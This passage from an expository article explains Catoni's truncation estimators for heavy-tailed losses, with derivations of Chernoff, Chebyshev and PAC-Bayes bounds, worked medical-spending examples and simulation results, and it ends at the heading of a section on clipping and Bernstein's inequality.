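# Catoni-style truncation of heavy-tailed losses and the PAC-Bayes bounds built on it

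## Heavy-tailed losses and why averaging them fails

Catoni-style truncation is a technique in statistics and machine-learning theory for judging predictors whose errors are mostly modest and now and then enormous. The French mathematician Olivier Catoni developed it around 2010. The usual way to judge a predictor is to average its errors over a sample of data, and one huge error can ruin that average. Catoni's remedy first passes each error through a function, written psi, that leaves small values almost untouched and damps large ones. Much of the theory built on this idea takes the form of PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees for predictors drawn at random from a distribution that the data have shaped. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

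### Loss, risk and a few very large bills

Suppose an insurer wants to predict what each of its members will spend on medical care next year. A *predictor* h is a rule that predicts a dollar amount from what the insurer knows about a person. The *loss* measures the prediction's error, for instance as the squared difference between the prediction and the bill. The *risk* R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new person from the same population. The insurer can't compute the risk because it doesn't know the population's distribution, so it uses the *empirical risk*, the average loss of h over n people whose bills are already known. If the insurer picks h from some class of predictors, the *excess risk* of h is R(h) minus the smallest risk in the class.

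According to KFF's *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026), five percent of Americans accounted for nearly half of all health spending in 2023, at an average of $72,918 each, and the top one percent averaged $150,467. Those figures imply a mean of roughly $7,300 for the whole population. If a predictor assigns $7,300 to everybody, a person with a $500 bill produces a squared loss of about 46 million, and a person with a $150,467 bill produces about 20 billion, more than 400 times as much. The empirical risk therefore varies widely between samples, because a random sample of 100 people contains nobody from the top one percent about 37 percent of the time and three or more of them about 8 percent of the time.

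Discarding the extreme cases as outliers would remove a large part of what the insurer has to pay for. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the top one percent accounted for 21.7 percent of all spending in 2022, and the entire bottom half for under 3 percent. In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni (2011) distinguishes his problem from classical robust statistics for this reason. Robust statistics assumes that the data lie near some known parametric model and may replace the mean with another measure of location, whereas Catoni wants to estimate the mean itself, with the extreme cases included.

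A random variable X has a finite *exponential moment* if E[exp(tX)] is finite for some t > 0. From here on, a *heavy-tailed loss* is one with no finite exponential moment, and we assume only that a few ordinary moments, such as E[X] and E[X²], are finite. For example, if the density of X falls off like x⁻⁴, then X has finite mean and variance, but E[exp(tX)] is infinite for every t > 0 because exp(tx) grows faster than any power of x.

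Being heavy-tailed is a stronger condition than being unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared, absolute and Huber losses (the Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) and the cross-entropy loss of classification as standard unbounded losses. If prediction errors are Gaussian, the squared loss ℓ still has a finite exponential moment E[exp(tℓ)] for small t > 0, so it is not heavy-tailed. Whether a loss is heavy-tailed depends on the data, but squaring the error makes the tail heavier. The squared loss has finite variance only if the prediction error has a finite fourth moment. Some losses have infinite variance, and Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026) point to work on them in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*.

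### The Chernoff method

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the losses of one fixed predictor on n independent data points, with common mean m (the risk) and variance v, and let M be their average (the empirical risk). The Chernoff method is the standard way in learning theory to bound the probability that M exceeds m by s or more.

Pick any t above 0. The event M − m ≥ s is the same event as

exp(t × sum of (Xᵢ − m)) ≥ exp(tns),

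because the exponential function is increasing. Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative variable reaches a level a to its expectation divided by a. Here the variable is the exponential on the left and a is exp(tns). Since the Xᵢ are independent, the expectation of the exponential of the sum splits into a product of n equal factors, and so

P(M − m ≥ s) ≤ ( E[exp(t(X − m))] × exp(−ts) )ⁿ.

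This holds for every t above 0, so one chooses the t that makes the right side smallest.

For Gaussian data E[exp(t(X − m))] equals exp(vt²/2). The best choice is t = s/v, and the bound becomes exp(−ns²/(2v)). Setting this equal to a small probability eps and solving for s gives

s = sqrt(2v log(1/eps)/n).

For losses between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound exp(t²C²/8), which replaces the Gaussian expression, and the same steps lead to s = C sqrt(log(1/eps)/(2n)). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the derivation line by line. In both cases the error depends on eps only through sqrt(log(1/eps)), so reducing the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies the error by about 1.7. An estimate has *sub-Gaussian deviations* if, with probability 1 − delta, its error is of order sqrt(v log(1/delta)/n), as it is for the average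 of Gaussian data.

With a heavy-tailed loss, the method fails at the Markov step because the expectation of exp(t(X − m)) is infinite for every t above 0, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The average itself also generally behaves badly. Eshima and colleagues recall that for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, a large error in the average comes almost entirely from a single extreme observation, which is called the big-jump phenomenon. The chance of a large error is then about n times the chance of one sufficiently extreme observation, which shrinks like a power of the distance from the mean rather than exponentially, as it would for a Gaussian.

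For non-negative losses, the Chernoff method still controls how far the average falls below the risk, because exp(−tX) never exceeds 1. With heavy tails, it fails to control how far the average rises above the risk. A single very large loss can give a good predictor a high average, and a procedure that selects the smallest average will then discard it.

### What the average costs under a finite variance

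If the variance is all one has, the classical tool is Chebyshev's inequality, which is Markov's inequality applied to (M − m)². The expectation of (M − m)² is v/n, so the probability that M misses m by s or more, in either direction, is at most v/(ns²). Setting this equal to 2 eps (eps for each side) gives, with probability at least 1 − 2 eps,

|M − m| ≤ sqrt(v/(2n × eps)).

The Chebyshev bound depends on n in the same way as the Gaussian bound, but it depends on 1/eps instead of log(1/eps). For n = 1,000, v = 1 and eps = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev gives an error bound of sqrt(500), about 22.4, while the Gaussian expression sqrt(2v log(1/eps)/n) gives about 0.17. Reducing the Chebyshev bound to 0.17 would take about 18 million observations.

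Chebyshev's inequality is crude, so it is fair to ask whether the average really does this badly. Catoni proved that in the worst case it does. For any variance v and any deviation s, he considers a variable with three possible values, −ns, 0 and ns, and gives each of the two outer values probability v/(2n²s²). The mean is 0 and the variance is v. If exactly one of the n observations lands on ns and the rest are 0, the average is exactly s, and therefore

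P(M ≥ s) ≥ (v/(2ns²)) × (1 − v/(n²s²))ⁿ⁻¹.

Rewritten in terms of eps, for eps up to 1/(2e), or about 0.18, some distribution with variance v makes the average miss by at least sqrt(v/(2n × eps)) × (1 − 2e × eps/n)^((n−1)/2) with probability at least 2 eps. The last factor is close to 1, which leaves almost no gap between this lower bound and Chebyshev's upper bound. For n = 1,000 and v = 1 the numbers are:

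| eps | Chebyshev, upper bound | Catoni, lower bound for the worst distribution | Gaussian expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.118 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0.166 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 707 | 707 | 0.204 |

At eps = 0.05 the average has little to apologise for. The trouble is all at high confidence.

In the distribution behind the row for 10⁻⁶, the outer values are about ±22,400, each with probability one in a billion. All but about two samples in a million consist entirely of zeros, and in those the average is exactly right. In the remaining two it is off by 22.4. The mean squared error is still 0.001, the same v/n that Gaussian data would give, so measuring estimators by mean squared error does not reveal the problem. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) warn in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*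 that this measure may mislead, because when the error is not well concentrated, its expected square gives little information about its typical size.

The three-point distribution is contrived, and it changes with n and eps. For a fixed distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the average's errors approximately Gaussian as n grows, and Catoni suggests that this may be why the weakness went unnoticed for so long. But the theorem only describes the limit, so it gives no guarantee at n = 1,000 and eps = 10⁻⁶. The weakness also appears with less contrived distributions. In Catoni's simulations with mixtures of two or three Gaussians and between 100 and 2,000 observations, other estimators could shorten the confidence interval by more than a quarter.

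Assuming a fourth moment helps, though less than one might like. The *kurtosis* of X is the expectation of (X − m)⁴ divided by v², and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. Catoni's second lower bound applies when n is at least 16 and eps at most 1/n. It provides a distribution of kurtosis kappa for which, with probability at least 2 eps, the average misses by at least

((kappa − 1)(1 − 8 eps)/(4n × eps))^(1/4) × sqrt(v/n).

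The bound now grows like the fourth root of 1/eps rather than the square root. With n = 1,000, v = 1 and kurtosis 30, it is about 0.29 at eps = 10⁻⁶ and 1.64 at eps = 10⁻⁹, compared with Gaussian values of 0.17 and 0.20. At kurtosis 3 and eps = 10⁻⁶ it is only 0.15, which is below the Gaussian value and therefore uninformative. Roughly speaking, Catoni finds Gaussian behaviour up to confidence 1 − 1/n and a long tail beyond it.

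No estimator can do essentially better than the Gaussian rate. Catoni shows that for Gaussian data with known variance, no estimator has uniformly smaller deviations than the average. Lugosi and Mendelson present a more general result, due to Devroye and colleagues. If n is above 5 and delta is between 2 exp(−n/4) and 1/2, then for every estimator there is a distribution with variance v for which the error exceeds sqrt(v log(1/delta)/n) with probability at least delta. The proof compares two distributions. One puts a small probability p on a value c and the rest on 0, and the other puts p on −c and the rest on 0. With p of order log(2/delta)/n, both yield a sample of all zeros with probability at least 2 delta. On such a sample, any estimator must return the same answer for both distributions, although their means differ by 2pc. Sub-Gaussian deviation is therefore the right target, and the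 average falls far short of it for some distributions with finite variance.

### Choosing among many predictors

A failure probability of one in a million is often stricter than necessary for a single estimate, but it is justified when the data choose the predictor.

Suppose the insurer compares K predictors and keeps the one with the smallest empirical risk. The guarantee for a single fixed predictor does not apply to the selected one, because the choice depends on the data. The simplest fix is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of K estimates fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. To keep the total at most eps, it is enough that each estimate fails with probability at most eps/K.

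Catoni's example is choosing 10 variables out of 100, which can be done in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways. With eps = 0.05, the union bound requires each estimate to fail with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that level, with n = 1,000 and v = 1, the Gaussian expression is 0.26, whereas Chebyshev's is above 400,000. In general, with K candidates, the bound grows as sqrt(log K) under sub-Gaussian deviations and as sqrt(K) under Chebyshev. A greedy method that adds one variable at a time computes only about 1,000 estimates in this example, but the union bound still has to cover every set of variables at which the search might have ended, because the search depends on the data.

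For losses in [0, 1], the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality imply that, with probability at least 1 − eps, all K predictors satisfy R(h) ≤ empirical risk of h + sqrt(log(K/eps)/(2n)) at once. In Alquier's example, there are 100 classifiers and 1,000 data points, eps is 0.05, and the best classifier has an empirical error rate of 0.26. The added term is just under 0.062, so that classifier's true error rate is below 0.322 with probability at least 95 percent.

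### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound gives no useful guarantee when the class of predictors is infinite, as it is for linear regression with real coefficients. PAC-Bayes bounds extend it to such classes. We index the predictors by a parameter theta and, before seeing any data, fix a probability distribution nu over theta, called the *prior*. After seeing the data, we choose another distribution rho, the *posterior*, which can depend on the data in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. We predict by drawing theta from rho, and we bound the risk averaged over that draw. If the loss is convex, the same bound covers the single predictor that averages the predictions over rho.

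The price of letting the data choose is the *KL divergence*, or relative entropy,

KL(rho, nu) = ∫ log(drho/dnu) drho,

where drho/dnu is the density of rho relative to nu. The divergence is infinite if no such density exists. It is never negative, and it is zero only if rho equals nu. With a uniform prior on K predictors and a posterior that puts all its mass on one of them, KL(rho, nu) is log K, exactly the price the union bound charged. For two Gaussians in any dimension with the same covariance sigma² times the identity, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2 sigma². A posterior that stays near the prior is cheap even though the class is infinite.

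One identity makes the whole method work. For any bounded function g of theta,

log ∫ exp(g) dnu = sup over rho of { ∫ g drho − KL(rho, nu) }.

To check it, let nu_g be the distribution whose density against nu is exp(g)/∫ exp(g) dnu. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

KL(rho, nu_g) = KL(rho, nu) − ∫ g drho + log ∫ exp(g) dnu.

The left side is at least 0, so log ∫ exp(g) dnu is at least ∫ g drho − KL(rho, nu) for every rho, with equality when rho is nu_g. Alquier credits the general form of this variational formula to Donsker and Varadhan.

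The inequality that most of the later theory uses appears in a convenient form in Catoni and Giulini (2017), in *Dimension-free PAC-Bayesian bounds for matrices, vectors, and linear least squares regression*. Let f(theta, X) be any bounded function of the parameter and a data point. With probability at least 1 − delta, for all posteriors rho at once,

(1/n) × sum over i of ∫ f(theta, Xᵢ) drho ≤ ∫ log E[exp(f(theta, X))] drho + (KL(rho, nu) + log(1/delta))/n.

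The proof is the Chernoff method with one extra step. For each theta put

Z(theta) = sum over i of f(theta, Xᵢ) − n log E[exp(f(theta, X))].

By independence, E[exp(Z(theta))] is a product of n ratios, each equal to 1, so it equals 1 for every fixed theta. Because the prior nu does not depend on the data, we can swap the expectation over the data with the average over the prior, which gives E[∫ exp(Z) dnu] = 1. By the variational formula, the integral equals exp(W), where W is the supremum over rho of ∫ Z drho − KL(rho, nu). Hence E[exp(W)] = 1, and Markov's inequality gives P(W ≥ log(1/delta)) ≤ delta. So with probability at least 1 − delta, ∫ Z drho is below KL(rho, nu) + log(1/delta) for every rho at once, including any rho chosen using the data. Dividing by n finishes the proof.

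The classical bound for losses in [0, 1] drops out at once. Write r(theta) for the empirical risk, fix a number lambda above 0 in advance, and take f to be (lambda/n) times the risk of theta minus its loss at X. Hoeffding's inequality gives log E[exp(f)] ≤ lambda²/(8n²). Multiplying the general inequality by n/lambda then yields, with probability at least 1 − delta and for all rho,

∫ R drho ≤ ∫ r drho + lambda/(8n) + (KL(rho, nu) + log(1/delta))/lambda.

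The *Gibbs posterior*, whose density with respect to nu is proportional to exp(−lambda × r(theta)), minimizes the right side. This follows from the variational formula. With a uniform prior on K predictors and lambda = sqrt(8n log(K/delta)), a posterior that puts all its mass on a single predictor gives the same result as the union bound, which is 0.062 in the example with 100 classifiers.

Other versions don't use lambda, which is useful because the best lambda depends on KL(rho, nu), which usually depends on the data. McAllester's early bound adds sqrt((KL(rho, nu) + log(1/delta) + (5/2) log n + 8)/(2n − 1)) to the empirical risk, about 0.128 in the same example. Maurer's sharpening of a bound by Seeger implies an added term of sqrt((KL(rho, nu) + log(2 sqrt(n)/delta))/(2n)), about 0.077. These bounds are the standard for judging any bound for heavy-tailed losses. Their error is of order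 sqrt((KL(rho, nu) + log(1/delta))/n), up to a logarithm of n, and rho can depend on the data in any way.

If the losses lie in [0, C] instead, the added term grows in proportion to C. Medical bills are finite, so some C always exists, but it can be very large. If no bill can exceed $1 million, the squared loss can reach 10¹². With 100 predictors and 1,000 people, the added term is then about 6 × 10¹⁰, which corresponds to a typical prediction error of about $250,000 in a population whose mean bill is $7,300. If no bound C exists and the loss is heavy-tailed, setting f to a positive multiple of the loss makes the term E[exp(f(theta, X))] in the general inequality infinite. But f can be any bounded function of the loss for which log E[exp(f)] stays close to a multiple of the risk. Catoni designed psi to have that property when only the first two moments of the loss are finite.

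## Catoni's influence functions and the mean of one variable (2010–2012)

*High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (Catoni, 2009) grew out of work on regression. Catoni recalls that he was surprised to find that an estimator of a mean can have an exponentially small chance of a large error even when the data have only a finite variance. He then studied the case of a single variable separately because it allows tighter computations. Later authors build on the journal version, which he submitted in September 2010 and published in 2012.

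Let X be a real random variable, such as a loss, with mean m, variance v and raw second moment m2 = E[X²] = v + m². Let s be the *truncation scale*, the number by which we divide each loss before applying psi.

### The logarithmic envelope

An *influence function* psi is any non-decreasing function that satisfies, for every real x,

−log(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ psi(x) ≤ log(1 + x + x²/2).

These two bounds form the *logarithmic envelope*. The polynomials inside the logarithms multiply to 1 + x⁴/4, so the upper bound exceeds the lower by log(1 + x⁴/4). This gap is never negative, which leaves room for psi, and it is tiny near zero. Both bounds expand as x − x³/6 plus fourth-order terms, so psi must stay very close to the identity for small x.

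The envelope exists to make an exponential manageable. The series for exp(x) is 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, and its expectation involves every moment of the variable. The right half of the envelope gives exp(psi(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2, which stops at the square. Put x = X/s, take expectations and use 1 + y ≤ exp(y):

E[exp(psi(X/s))] ≤ 1 + m/s + m2/(2s²) ≤ exp(m/s + m2/(2s²)).

The left half gives the mirror image,

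E[exp(−psi(X/s))] ≤ exp(−m/s + m2/(2s²)).

Both hold for any distribution with a finite second moment. For distributions with infinite variance, later authors replaced x²/2 with a multiple of a lower power of |x|.

Many functions fit between the bounds, and Catoni gives the widest and the narrowest. The widest follows the upper bound for positive x and the lower bound for negative x. The narrowest follows the lower bound for x between 0 and 1 and the upper bound for x between −1 and 0. The lower bound reaches its maximum, log 2, at x = 1 and then decreases. Since psi must be non-decreasing, the narrowest choice stays at log 2 for x above 1, and likewise at −log 2 for x below −1. Catoni and Giulini later introduced a polynomial choice, psi(x) = x − x³/6 for |x| up to sqrt(2), with the constant values ±2 sqrt(2)/3 beyond. Both bounds have this polynomial as their Taylor expansion at 0 up to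 third order.

| psi | at 0.5 | at 1 | at 3 | at 500 | bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (ordinary average) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 500 | no |
| widest | 0.486 | 0.916 | 2.140 | 11.74 | no, grows like 2 log x |
| polynomial | 0.479 | 0.833 | 0.943 | 0.943 | yes, by 0.943 |
| narrowest | 0.470 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | yes, by 0.693 |

The proof that the polynomial fits needs only derivatives. Let f(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2). On the interval from −sqrt(2) to sqrt(2), psi′(x) = 1 − x²/2 and f′(x) = (1 + x)/(1 + x + x²/2), so

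(f′(x) − psi′(x)) × (1 + x + x²/2) = x³(2 + x)/4.

The second factor on the left is always positive, and so is 2 + x on this interval, so f′ − psi′ has the sign of x. The difference f − psi therefore falls until x = 0, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, which proves psi ≤ f on the interval. Beyond ±sqrt(2), psi is constant and f increases as x moves away from zero, so psi(x) ≤ f(x) everywhere. Since psi(−x) = −psi(x), the lower bound psi(x) ≥ −f(−x) follows.

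All the bounds below use only the envelope, so they are the same for every choice of psi. Catoni suggests the widest psi if the aim is to change the average as little as possible, since the average is optimal for Gaussian data. The bounded choices fit directly into the general PAC-Bayes inequality, which requires a bounded function. Of these, the polynomial also has an explicit formula for its expectation under Gaussian noise.

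### Averaging the truncated values

The simplest estimator averages the truncated values and scales the result back:

T = (s/n) × sum over i of psi(Xᵢ/s).

When the Xᵢ are the losses of one predictor, T is its *truncated risk*. We can now run the Chernoff method on T. By independence, the expectation of exp(sum of psi(Xᵢ/s)) is at most exp(nm/s + n × m2/(2s²)). Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − eps, the sum of the psi(Xᵢ/s) is below nm/s + n × m2/(2s²) + log(1/eps). Multiplying by s/n gives

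T < m + m2/(2s) + s log(1/eps)/n.

The same steps with −psi bound T from below, and each bound fails with probability at most eps. So with probability at least 1 − 2 eps,

|T − m| ≤ m2/(2s) + s log(1/eps)/n.

The term m2/(2s) limits the bias that truncation introduces, and it shrinks as s grows. The term s log(1/eps)/n limits the random fluctuation, and it grows with s. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at s² = n × m2/(2 log(1/eps)), and then

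|T − m| ≤ sqrt(2 m2 log(1/eps)/n).

Holland (2019) states the bound in this form in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, but his argument uses random 0–1 noise and a PAC-Bayes inequality. If only an upper bound on m2 is known, it can replace m2 in both s and the result.

Holland also considers badly chosen values of s. As s goes to infinity, T approaches the ordinary average. If s is so small that every |Xᵢ|/s exceeds sqrt(2), the polynomial psi returns ±0.943 for every observation. For a given s, T then depends only on how many observations are positive and how many are negative, and it approaches zero as s does.

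### One loss of 10,000

A sample of 999 losses of 1 and one loss of 10,000 has an average of 11.0. With s = 20 and the polynomial psi, each loss of 1 contributes 20 × psi(0.05), or 0.9996, and the large loss contributes 20 × 0.943, about 18.9. The truncated average is 1.02. It is 1.01 with the narrowest psi and 1.23 with the widest, under which the large loss contributes 235.

Whether 1.02 is a good estimate depends on the population. If a loss of 10,000 has probability one in a million and every other loss is 1, the true mean is 1.01, so the truncated average is almost exactly right and the ordinary average is off by about 10. If the probability is one in a thousand, the true mean is 11.0 and the truncated average is off by about 10.

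For non-negative losses the error from truncation always has the same sign. Since psi(x) ≤ x for x ≥ 0, T can never exceed the ordinary average, and its expectation lies below the true mean by up to m2/(2s). In the one-in-a-thousand population m2 is about 100,000, so at s = 20 this bound is 2,500, which is too loose to be useful. The formula for s at eps = 0.01 gives about 3,300 instead. The truncated average is then 4.1 with an error bound of 30, and the true mean is within that bound. At eps = 0.01, s = 20 is the right scale only if m2 is about 3.7, and a loss of 10,000 would then have to be rarer than about one in 27 million. The theory therefore justifies shrinking a large loss only when a bound on the second moment is already known, not because the loss looks odd in the sample.

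Some bias is unavoidable, so Catoni's estimator accepts a small bias and bounds it together with the fluctuation. A machine-learning researcher who heard Catoni present the result at a PAC-Bayes workshop wrote in a blog post, *A Variance only Deviation Bound*, that he had not believed it possible. The deviation bounds he knew, which go back to Bernstein's inequality, all depended on the range of the variable, and he assumed that an unbiased average is unstable without a limit on that range.

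### Solving for the centre

The bound for T depends on m2 = v + m², whereas the Gaussian benchmark depends only on v. Shifting all the data away from zero therefore loosens the bound for T, even though it should not make the mean harder to estimate. Holland's example is a variable with variance 1 and mean 10,000. With n = 1,000 and eps = 10⁻⁶, the bound for T is about 1,660, compared with 0.166 for the Gaussian expression.

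The cure is to truncate distances from the centre of the data instead of distances from zero. The centre is of course the thing we want to estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson explain the way out by noting that the ordinary average is the solution theta of the equation sum of (Xᵢ − theta) = 0. Catoni passes each term through psi. With alpha = 1/s, his main estimator is the solution of

sum over i of psi(alpha(Xᵢ − theta)) = 0.

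If psi is flat in places there may be several solutions, and any of them will do.

To bound the error, define

r(theta) = (1/(n × alpha)) × sum over i of psi(alpha(Xᵢ − theta)).

For a fixed theta this is just the averaged estimator applied to the shifted variable X − theta, whose mean is m − theta and whose raw second moment is v + (m − theta)². The upper bound on T therefore says that, with probability at least 1 − eps,

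r(theta) < m − theta + (alpha/2)(v + (m − theta)²) + log(1/eps)/(n × alpha).

We look for a point slightly above m at which the right side is zero. Write it as m + eta. The condition is

eta = (alpha/2)(v + eta²) + log(1/eps)/(n × alpha).

For a given eta, the right side is smallest at alpha = sqrt(2 log(1/eps)/(n(v + eta²))), where it equals sqrt(2(v + eta²) log(1/eps)/n). Setting this equal to eta, squaring and solving gives

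eta = sqrt(2v log(1/eps)/(n − 2 log(1/eps))),

provided that n exceeds 2 log(1/eps). With this alpha, r(m + eta) is negative with probability at least 1 − eps. Since psi is non-decreasing, r can only fall as theta rises, and r is zero at the estimate, so the estimate lies below m + eta. The mirror argument at m − eta bounds it from below. With probability at least 1 − 2 eps, the estimate is within eta of m.

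The proof evaluates r at only two points, m − eta and m + eta, and neither depends on the data, so it needs no union bound over theta. The proof does require psi to be non-decreasing, and Catoni's first version of psi was not. In 2009 he used the midpoint between the upper and lower bounds of the envelope, which rises to 0.88 at x = sqrt(2) and then falls back towards zero. In the later paper he thanks an anonymous referee for pointing out the benefits of a non-decreasing function.

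For n = 1,000, v = 1 and eps = 10⁻⁶, 2 log(1/eps) is 27.6 and the bound eta is sqrt(27.6/972.4), or about 0.169. The Gaussian expression gives 0.166. Chebyshev's bound for the ordinary average, which is nearly exact in the worst case, gives 22.4. The corresponding truncation scale is s = 1/alpha = 6.1 standard deviations, so the polynomial psi becomes flat at about 8.6 standard deviations from the centre, and very few observations lie that far out. At eps = 10⁻⁹, eta rises only to 0.208. In the less extreme case of 100 observations and eps = 0.01, eta is still less than half the worst-case error of the average.

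Catoni computes the solution iteratively, starting from the ordinary average and repeatedly replacing theta with theta + r(theta). Here r(theta) is the averaged estimator applied to the data after subtracting the current theta. Two steps were enough in all his examples. In the sample of 999 ones and one 10,000, with s = 20 and the polynomial psi, the iteration goes from 11.0 to 1.44 and then to 1.02.

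The same proof covers independent observations with different distributions. In that case, m is the average of their means and v is the average of E[(Xᵢ − m)²].

### Centring on part of the sample

The root-finding estimator has no explicit formula, which makes it awkward to average over a posterior or minimize over predictors. The averaged estimator is a plain sum, and *sample splitting* removes most of the dependence on m while keeping that form. Holland and, for random vectors, Catoni and Giulini use the first k observations to compute a rough centre c, subtract c from the remaining n − k, apply the averaged estimator to the shifted data and add c back.

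The analysis applies the bound for T twice. With probability at least 1 − 2 eps, the centre c is within e = sqrt(2 m2 log(1/eps)/k) of m. Because c does not depend on the remaining observations, we can treat it as fixed, and the second moment of X − c is then at most v + e². Using this value to set s in the second stage, we get a total error of at most

sqrt(2(v + e²) log(1/eps)/(n − k))

with probability at least 1 − 4 eps.

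For n = 1,000, v = 1, m = 3 and eps = 10⁻⁶, the averaged estimator without centring has a bound of 0.53. Using 300 observations to estimate the centre reduces the bound to 0.28, still well above the root-finding estimator's 0.169. Catoni and Giulini suggest using k = sqrt(n) observations for the centre, so that the loss from splitting the sample vanishes as n grows. At n = 1,000, k is only about 32, and the bound falls only to 0.52.

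If the mean is very far from zero, a single split is not enough. In Holland's example with mean 10,000, the best split is half and half, but it only reduces the bound from about 1,660 to about 550. One can then repeat the centring.

Catoni had already done this in 2009 without setting data aside. He starts from a guess whose error has a known bound, applies the averaged estimator around it, and uses the result as the next guess. Since each new guess depends on the same data, the bound for a fixed centre no longer applies. He therefore uses a PAC-Bayes argument, although he is estimating a single number and there are no predictors. He adds a little uniform random noise to the guess and treats the noisy guess as a draw from a posterior. If the noise is a tenth as wide as the current error bound, the KL divergence from a suitable uniform prior is log 11, about 2.4, which is added to log(1/eps).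 With n = 1,000, v = 1, a total eps of 10⁻⁶ and a first guess that may be off by 10, his formulas give error bounds of 1.80, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.19 after one, two, three and four rounds.

### How close to the best possible

As n grows, the bound for the root-finding estimator approaches sqrt(2) × sqrt(v log(1/eps)/n). In *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) use Catoni's lower bound for Gaussian data to show that no estimator can have a constant below sqrt(2) at high confidence. Other estimators reach the same rate with larger constants. The *median of means* splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Its constant in Lugosi and Mendelson is sqrt(32), or four times sqrt(2), which gives a bound of about 0.65 in the example where Catoni's estimator has 0.169. Their trimmed mean, which uses half the data to choose the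 cutoffs for the other half, has a constant of 9. But neither estimator requires the variance, whereas Catoni's, at least in this basic form, needs v or an upper bound on it.

Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, derive the form of Catoni's envelope from an optimization problem. They fix an error margin and search over all non-decreasing psi for the one whose failure probability falls fastest with n. The problem is convex, its dual has only two parameters, and the optimality conditions require psi to lie between two logarithmic bounds of Catoni's type. Catoni's own envelope is a slightly suboptimal member of this family. With the best member, the chance of overshooting by more than eta is at most (1 + eta²/v)^(−n/2), and no estimator can achieve a faster exponential rate in the worst case. For n = 1,000, v = 1 and eps =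 10⁻⁶, this improves the error bound only from 0.1686 to 0.1674.

The estimator depends on eps through alpha. Setting alpha = sqrt(2/(nv)) removes this dependence, but the error bound then grows in proportion to 1 + log(1/eps) instead of its square root. In the same example, the bound is 0.33. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that some such loss is inevitable, because no single estimator has sub-Gaussian deviations at two widely separated confidence levels without further information about the distribution.

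The bias of the root-finding estimator is harder to work out than that of T, because the estimator has no explicit formula whose expectation we can take. Cai, Li and Xu (2026), in *Berry–Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation*, show that it estimates the solution u of E[psi(alpha(X − u))] = 0. If the distribution is symmetric about m and psi is odd, u equals m. In general the two differ, by at most alpha × v/sqrt(1 − alpha² × v). In the running example this bound is 0.166, and the argument in their proof gives about half of that, so in the worst case bias could account for roughly half of the guaranteed error. When the variance is finite, the estimator has the same Gaussian limit around u as the ordinary average has around m, so truncation does not make the estimate noisier in large samples.

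Catoni's estimator is still used for its sharp constants. Smola (2026), in *One-Bit Estimators via the Balanced Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform*, studies compressed vectors that a search system uses to estimate the similarity between a query and many stored items. Each estimate is an average over random projections. Smola makes most entries of each projection zero to speed up the compression, but this gives the terms of the average heavier tails. When he replaces the average with Catoni's estimator, the number of non-zero entries required per projection no longer depends on the desired accuracy.

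### Simulations with Gaussian mixtures

An estimator with a guarantee for the worst distribution might be less accurate on ordinary ones. To test this, Catoni simulated data from mixtures of Gaussians and compared the quantiles of the absolute error, usually over 1,000 repetitions.

His first mixture has three Gaussian components, with means 2, −2 and 0, standard deviations 1, 1 and 30, and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The overall mean is 1, the variance 93.5 and the kurtosis about 28. With n = 100 and eps = 0.05, the root-finding estimator had smaller errors than the sample average at every quantile. Replacing the true variance with the usual sample estimate did not worsen the results, although Catoni had no proof that this would work. At n = 1,000 the differences between the estimators had nearly vanished.

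The disturbance is rarer in the second mixture, where 99 percent of the observations are standard Gaussian and 1 percent have standard deviation 30, which gives a kurtosis of 243.5. The new estimator, tuned to eps = 0.005, could still beat the average on this mixture at n = 1,000.

The third mixture is strongly asymmetric, with 5 percent of its observations centred at −30 and 1 percent at +20. With eps = 0.05, the estimator was more accurate than the sample average at every quantile. With eps = 0.0005, which truncates more, it was better at high quantiles but worse at low ones. The loss at low quantiles comes from bias, because guarding against very rare events in asymmetric data makes the estimator less accurate in typical samples. On purely Gaussian data the estimator and the average coincided, as expected, since psi only starts to bend noticeably several standard deviations from the centre.

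These experiments used only a thousand repetitions, so they give little information about events rarer than one in a thousand. The theory predicts the largest gains for those events, and Catoni regards the bounds as the better guide there. The experiments also show Catoni's estimator outperforming the average only on data for which the Chernoff method works, because mixtures of Gaussians have finite exponential moments and so are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

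The first experiment also includes the sample median, a standard tool of robust statistics. With 1,000 observations, it visibly clustered around a value other than the mean because the distribution is not symmetric. Catoni's functions psi resemble those of Peter Huber, who founded much of robust statistics. In that field, the truncation scale depends on how much of the sample might be contaminated, not on the number of observations n. Catoni's scale grows like sqrt(n). At eps = 10⁻⁶ it is about 6 standard deviations for 1,000 observations and about 190 for a million, so his method truncates far less than a statistician would who suspected that some of the data were wrong. Huber also studied the asymptotic variance of estimators, whereas Catoni bounds the probability of a large error at a given n.

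## Clipping and Bernstein's inequality as a second route

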